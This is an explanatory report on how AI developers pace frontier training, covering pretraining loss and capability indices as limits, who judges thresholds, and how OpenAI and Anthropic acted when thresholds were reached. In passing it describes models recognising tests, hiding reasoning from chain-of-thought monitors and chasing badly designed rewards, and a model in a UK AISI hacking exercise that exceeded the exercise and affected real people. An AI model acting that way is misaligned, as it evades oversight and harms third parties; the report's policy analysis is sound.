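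Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for each token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

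Perplexity = *e*^*L*

*N* is the number of tokens, and *L* is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is the average of their negative natural logarithms, 1.07. The perplexity is 2.9, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both. Pachocki calls such a model a compressor because a program can use its predictions to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so better predictions make a smaller file.

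OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. The table converts some of the published figures. Its last column is the probability the model typically assigned to the correct token (the geometric mean, *e*^−*L*).

| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
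| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the faster rate continued, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, reaching those levels would have taken roughly one and a half and two and a half years. At the faster rate, companies would have until about February 2027 to agree on a limit before models reached the range.

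The curve may not be exact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admitted the test sample was small. Ord also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which could improve their results on a test made of code.

### What Pachocki proposed and left open

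Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and says that companies may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become harder to audit and more aware of when someone is testing them. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out.

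This leaves most of a conditional position unspecified. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He also doesn't name a judge, and "other measurements" could mean almost anything. Three OpenAI employees responded to early criticism by saying the company wasn't making a specific proposal. That is a fair defence of an essay meant to start a negotiation, but no company has yet promised to stop at any particular number.

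The milestone is a second trigger, which would allow development to continue once it was reached. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody has a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find one soon. If he is right, the companies would have to choose between a permanent limit and a milestone weak enough to meet.

### Kaplan's reply

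Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The table shows Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 reports them. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models into one score.

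| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
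| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, while OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 more than three years later. Claude 1 was not the better model. The companies measured loss on different data, and Anthropic also splits text into more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out. If one company's model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with a loss of 0.80 per token, and another's splits it into 2,000 with a loss of 0.52, both have a total loss of 1,040 and predict the passage equally well. Every Claude model, starting with the first, would have crossed a common limit of 0.70 on the published figures. Companies could fix this by testing on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

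Kaplan's main objection would remain, because pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The three Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose by more than 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o (loss 0.904), o1 (0.904) and o3 (0.902) scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

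These comparisons are convincing for 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning drove much of the progress, but loss does better in Anthropic's own figures for 2026. Sorting the seven models from Fable 5 onwards by loss gives almost the same order as sorting them by AECI, with only Opus 5.5 and the August internal model swapped. Loss can evidently rank one company's models well for a while, but nobody can count on that lasting through the next change in training methods.

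Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He used linear regression on 19 reasoning models with published weights to predict a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its loss, adjusted for tokenizer differences. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3-point rate for the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). Changing the test text from code to web pages made little difference, which partly answers Ord's concern. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to leading companies' private models. Progress under a limit could also be faster than he estimated, because developers would have a reason to put more effort into later training.

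Kaplan also worried that companies under a pretraining limit might shift their effort to very intense reinforcement learning on small, cheap models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores in ways its developers didn't want. As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, Kaplan cited four models that went through later training together. In automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67.

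Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledged. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well partly because it knew it was in one. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that models with lower pretraining loss are consistently better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted that this happens but expected the monitoring models to improve as well. The two chief scientists disagree partly about whether hidden reasoning or badly aimed rewards are the greater danger, and there is little public evidence to settle the question.

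### Gaming and stored-up progress

Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could raise it at almost no cost. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this from Kaplan's reply, such as changing how training winds down at the end, adding a second training objective, or replacing next-token prediction. A company could do this without setting out to cheat, by choosing whichever of several equally good training methods kept it from crossing the limit.

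In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, give an extreme example of how a capable model can have high perplexity. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite.

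A less absurd trick would be to scale each of a model's probabilities down to 90 percent of its value and spread the remaining 10 percent evenly over all possible tokens. The model would rank the tokens exactly as before, but its loss would rise by about 0.1, since −ln 0.9 is 0.105. That would take GPT-6.2 Astra from 0.761 to about 0.866, close to GPT-4.5's loss, although GPT-4.5 came out more than a year and a half earlier.

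An auditor with access to the model could spot and reverse that change. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has an ordinary technical reason for a new training objective or a new way of splitting text into tokens. A limit that depends on this judgement loses some of the simplicity that made a number attractive.

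They also worry about what they call overhang. A limit on finished models doesn't stop researchers from discovering better training methods, so a company could store them up while it waited. If the limit were lifted or the company broke it, the next model could make up much of the lost progress at once. Someone could also steal the methods and use them without any limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic raised the same problem.

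Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on training loss if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They argue that slower progress now gives more time for safety work, and that overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later surge does more harm than the delay did good. The companies might also lift the limit gradually, or never. Auditors would probably notice the worst attempts to game the limit, and the companies could then improve the rule. Leaving out reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete, but extending an existing standard is easier than creating a new one. They would support the limit more strongly if it also restricted research into better training methods.

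Their argument depends on their view that AI development should slow down right away, which not every supporter of conditional positions shares. Because they hold that view, it matters little to them that nobody knows which capabilities will appear at a given loss. Someone who wants restrictions only when a particular danger arrives needs to know this. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's curve.

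### Composite capability indices

Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model. 机器之心 lists these as a composite capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how far AI is speeding up AI research and how much humans remain involved. Kaplan also wanted outside evaluators inside the companies and a delay of some days before a new internal model starts work on AI research. A rule built from this list would need a threshold for each measure and a way to handle conflicting results. Lorica thinks AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

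Of these measures, the index is the closest rival to loss as a single number. It can also outlast individual benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-4.1 had already scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to Understanding AI. The Epoch index does this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Its method, item response theory, comes from exam design:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

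*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *D* is 150 and *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 170 should score 88 percent. Researchers fit these values to all the known results. The fit doesn't require a score for every model on every benchmark, so researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

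The result is an estimate with a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov puts Epoch's trend for the best models at 16.6 points a year, so the interval spans about five months of progress. A policy that sets a limit on the index would need the same rule for doubtful cases as one that sets a pass mark on a 40-task test.

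A developer gives up more by gaming an index than by gaming loss, because a model that really does badly on many useful tasks is a worse product. A developer could also get a low score by lying about the results, but Kaplan argued that this is easier for auditors to catch. A third way is to test a good model under poor conditions, for example by giving it less time to work. Test settings can also differ without any bad intent, as in Anthropic's own comparison, which tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. That comparison also relies mostly on private benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce its scores or compare them directly with Epoch's.

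| Measure | Does it track danger? | Can outsiders compare developers? | How easy is it to game? | When is it known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less as methods improve | Yes, if the rule fixes what to count | Fairly easy if work in other runs doesn't count | Before training |
| Pretraining loss | Often well within one company, but it misses reinforcement learning | Only with shared text and a per-character score | Easy without auditors | During pretraining |
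| Composite index | It tracks general ability, not any one danger | Only with shared tests and settings | Harder, but test settings matter | After later training |

The index measures ability most directly but gives the least warning. By the time evaluators can score a finished model, its developer may already be using it for research. A buffer of fixed size also gives less time when progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so the same buffer would have lasted about half as long.

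None of these three numbers can replace a test for a specific danger. A model built for biology could score poorly on a general index and still help someone make a weapon. The numbers are better used to decide when to run such tests. A rule could require a company to arrange for evaluators when it plans a training run above a compute threshold, and to test the model before and after reinforcement learning when loss reaches a new low. A wrong number would then lead to some unnecessary testing or a late start to testing, which is a much smaller mistake than stopping GPT-4.5 and letting o3 through.

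## Who declares that a threshold has been reached

Developers usually decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold, which creates the conflict of interest that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Finding that a model has crossed the threshold burdens the developer, but if the developer wrongly finds that it hasn't, most of the harm would fall on other people.

Suppose safeguards would cost a company $200 million. Releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $10 billion of damage on average, of which the company would bear $1 billion. A judge who counted all the damage would order the safeguards once the chance that the model is dangerous passed 2 percent, while one who counted only the company's losses would wait until it passed 20 percent. Two honest judges could therefore reach different decisions from the same test scores.

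When test results are unclear, much depends on what evidence the judge sees, what it may publish and whether it can overrule the company.

### Committees and officers inside the company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the threat models behind each threshold and recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group is close to the people who run the tests, so it probably sees more of the evidence than any outsider, but its members work for the executives they advise. A company judging itself can still reach a conclusion that costs it money, as OpenAI did when it declared Astra Critical.

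Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. Staff experts draft the assessment, and at least 200 employees receive it unredacted. The company later informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. The board and the trust need to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

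The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives staff reports of possible violations. One person therefore helps decide what a threshold means, whether a model has crossed it and whether the wording should change, although the board must approve any change.

Anthropic's policy also makes external review depend on the company's own judgment. It requires full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model hasn't crossed it, the requirement doesn't apply. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, which partly fixes this.

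### Outside reviewers

When Anthropic commissions a full review, the reviewers get a nearly complete copy of the risk report. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Trust has to approve them. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But the chief executive and the officer still make the decision.

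METR has done most of this work so far. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and found that the company's February report didn't adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026).

METR's October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment "very low" in February but raised the rating to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic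 had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

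Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its own methods could miss a problem. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but this offers little reassurance because the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement with Anthropic may not hold for long, because limited capabilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives. The report covered models up to July 15, and by the time the review came out on October 20, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

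### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewing a finished report or model can miss much of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: a model can do damage inside the company long before its release, it may recognise that it is being tested, and the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But Anthropic provided an example of a procedural problem that no test of the model's abilities would have revealed. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

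In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. It was also using SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. The six METR staff have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

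In November, deeper access led METR to think that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them had been low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private account gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Without access to the private account, METR couldn't have told the public how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup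 was.

The public still couldn't check METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss and noted that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of it. The October review had involved less access and no redactions, which suggests that evaluators who are given more confidential information may end up publishing less of their evidence.

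OpenAI's version is narrower, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge. In November, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they had less access than an employee. OpenAI gives each group the resources it needs for a particular project. METR, for example, is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and sets its own priorities within that run.

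Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. That protection is useful, but a company could still use the confirmation rule to keep an awkward remark out of the report. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work.

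The harshest objection to these arrangements comes from *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges thinks undermines its refusal to take their money. He adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by a foundation whose main donors are investors in Anthropic.

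These ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. But METR has published several findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so its record is better than the ties alone would suggest. METR's lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access. METR also can't make the company treat a threshold as crossed, whatever it concludes.

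### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need a developer's approval to keep operating. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on worrying behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a hacking exercise. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside a further report from the institute.

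The incident also shows why a judge needs someone to check its work. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, a standard practice it has since changed, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release were off. The institute can publish an unfavourable result, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and can't stop a release.

| Judge | What it sees | What it may publish | Can it overrule the company? |
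|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal evidence on models and safeguards | What the company allows | No, but the board can reverse leadership's decision |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | All the company's evidence | A risk report that discloses each redaction | They decide for the company, with board and Trust approval in one case |
| Reviewers in a full Anthropic review | A nearly complete risk report | Anything that isn't confidential | No |
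| METR's October 2026 reviewers | The internal risk report only | Their review, subject to a veto that Anthropic didn't use | No |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Its conclusions, with some evidence redacted | No |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Material chosen for each project | Findings, with limits on confidential evidence and staff remarks | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers provide, sometimes without safeguards | Its findings, including unfavourable ones | No |

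### The AGI clause

The board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit had the authority to determine when the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and for several years billions of dollars depended on that authority. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft first invested in the company in 2019 and received rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control instead of an investor's.

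OpenAI's definition of AGI didn't specify which work counted, how much of it was "most", or what test to use, so in practice the board could decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI also had an incentive to declare AGI, the reverse of the usual incentive, because doing so would free it from obligations to Microsoft. In a February 2025 interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies declaring their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He had an interest in saying so, but he was right that a developer could choose a convenient test.

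Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued to have a California court rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He dropped the case in June 2024, before the court had decided the question.

The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. According to Wired, Microsoft had to approve any finding that this definition had been met, while OpenAI's board kept a separate right to declare AGI under the original definition.

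The reported profit condition would still require judgment, although a profit figure seems more objective than "most economically valuable work". The condition was about the ability to earn profits, which someone would have to forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of capability. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular assistant that can't do most jobs, or very little from a far more capable system if competitors sold something similar cheaply.

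In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. They didn't announce who would sit on the panel or what test it would use. They also reduced what depended on its verdict. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but as the companies described it, the panel would act only after a declaration, so it would have nothing to verify if OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it.

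The companies changed the contract again in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technical progress. Neither the licence nor the payments depended on a declaration of AGI any more. That removed an incentive to make a false declaration, but it also removed the original protection, under which AGI would have stayed outside Microsoft's licence.

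### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, but did not name who would decide when this had happened. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

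OpenAI's leaders were the obvious people to declare the condition met, but they would have had to drop out of the race because of a competitor's research, most of which they couldn't see. The competitor would know more about its progress, but it would gain OpenAI's help and lose a rival by exaggerating its chances, so OpenAI would have good reason to doubt it. An outside panel with access to both companies could have estimated the probability, but the Charter didn't provide for one. Even such a panel would have had to decide what made a project value-aligned, and no experiment can show that a project's chance of success has passed 50 percent.

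In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic with a focus on safety, and its forecast fell within the two years named in OpenAI's Charter, so it could plausibly have argued that it met the Charter's condition. OpenAI could have replied that the forecast was too optimistic, that "powerful AI" wasn't AGI, or that OpenAI was just as close. OpenAI kept competing, and nobody had the authority to rule on whether it had broken its promise.

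## What companies did when a threshold was reached

Nobody could determine whether OpenAI's promise to stop competing applied, but some later promises are easier to check because the companies announced when the conditions applied. The four best-documented cases, one at Anthropic and three at OpenAI, happened between May 2025 and September 2026. In each case, the company first acted because it couldn't rule out a capability, before anyone had shown that the model had it.

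### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it reached an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of these safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of the model and others to prevent theft of its weights. Anthropic had also decided in advance that if it couldn't show a model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it.

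Claude Opus 4 was the first model to raise that doubt. In one of Anthropic's tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Scores averaged 25 percent for those who had only the internet and 63 percent for those who also had Opus 4. The groups were small, each average had a margin of about 13 percentage points, and the test did not measure whether anyone could carry out their plan, so the result was only weak evidence that the model was dangerous. It still made it hard to argue that the model was safe.

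Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that requires them, but could not rule this out as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a programme for finding and fixing ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights.

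Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement. ASL-3 security previously had to protect the weights from theft by Anthropic's own employees, among others. The new version made an exception for employees who had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that outsiders didn't know how many employees the exception covered or which systems counted.

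Anthropic had a reasonable case for the exception, because theft by an employee with legitimate access is among the hardest kinds to prevent. But it could have made that case when it wrote the standard, or delayed Opus 4 until the company met the original standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic would have missed its own requirement without the exception, although the company didn't say so.

The misuse safeguards also had a gap. The public release had the promised protections from the first day, but within its own operations Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its biological weapons filters. These chats began in the same month as the activation and continued for almost a year.

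### OpenAI's High rating for biology, July 2025

OpenAI's framework requires a model rated High for biology to have security controls that protect the model, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, OpenAI described how it was expanding its testing and strengthening its protections.

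On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI called the rating a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By launch, it had trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and set up automatic screening of conversations and procedures for banning users. OpenAI had therefore taken the promised steps on time, although it also judged whether they reduced the risk enough.

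More than a year later, OpenAI's High rating for biology was still a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a model released that September, describes four tests of whether a model has reached that level. Astra exceeded the pass mark on three, but OpenAI thinks two of those may be saturated. OpenAI also says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

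One of the three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 80 percent, Astra scored 63 percent and refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, because a model may be able to answer questions it refuses, and this raised the score to 90 percent. A company that counted them as wrong would have placed Astra below the pass mark. The burden of proof can therefore affect how a company calculates a score as well as what it does with the result.

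### OpenAI's High rating for cybersecurity, February 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built mainly for programming and the first that it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI again said it lacked definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach. It added safeguards against misuse and set up a programme to give vetted security professionals fuller access.

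If a model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", because a model that is good at hacking might use that skill against the company's own controls. A High rating for biology doesn't carry this requirement. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had gone ahead with GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

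OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the duty to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said indirect tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute is about how to read one table in the framework. The table mentions autonomy in the column that explains the risk ("In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability") but not in the adjacent column of required safeguards. A separate passage on autonomy requires a misalignment report for models rated High in any category, but the wording could cover all such models or only the autonomous ones.

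The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, because most readers would expect to find a duty in the column that lists duties. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning, but it could have corrected the text before a release depended on it.

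OpenAI also used a different burden of proof for each half of its condition. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking abilities because it couldn't rule them out, but it didn't assume the model was autonomous, even though its evidence on autonomy was only indirect. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the duty would have applied on either reading.

OpenAI's text did not clearly require it to treat a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, whereas Anthropic had made this practice a rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and European law, mentions the practice only as something the company has done "out of an abundance of caution", so OpenAI could stop without breaking a promise.

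### What OpenAI promised about Critical models

A Critical rating restricts development as well as release. The first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023), allowed the company to keep developing a model only if it had "a post-mitigation score of 'high' or below". This score measures the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI could keep making a Critical model safer, but could resume making it more capable only if it had reasonable assurance that this was safe. It also needed "dependable evidence" that the model wouldn't start on catastrophic tasks without explicit instructions.

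The 2025 version requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". On a literal reading, the halt ends once the standards are written, which could take a few days, even though building protections that meet them could take months. Elsewhere, the document requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, and only this second condition requires the protections to work.

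OpenAI had defined its safeguards in some detail for models with High capabilities, but AI Lab Watch pointed out in 2025 that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on August 18, 2026, when it already suspected that one of its models had reached the Critical level.

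### The evidence about Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days and on expert assessments. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

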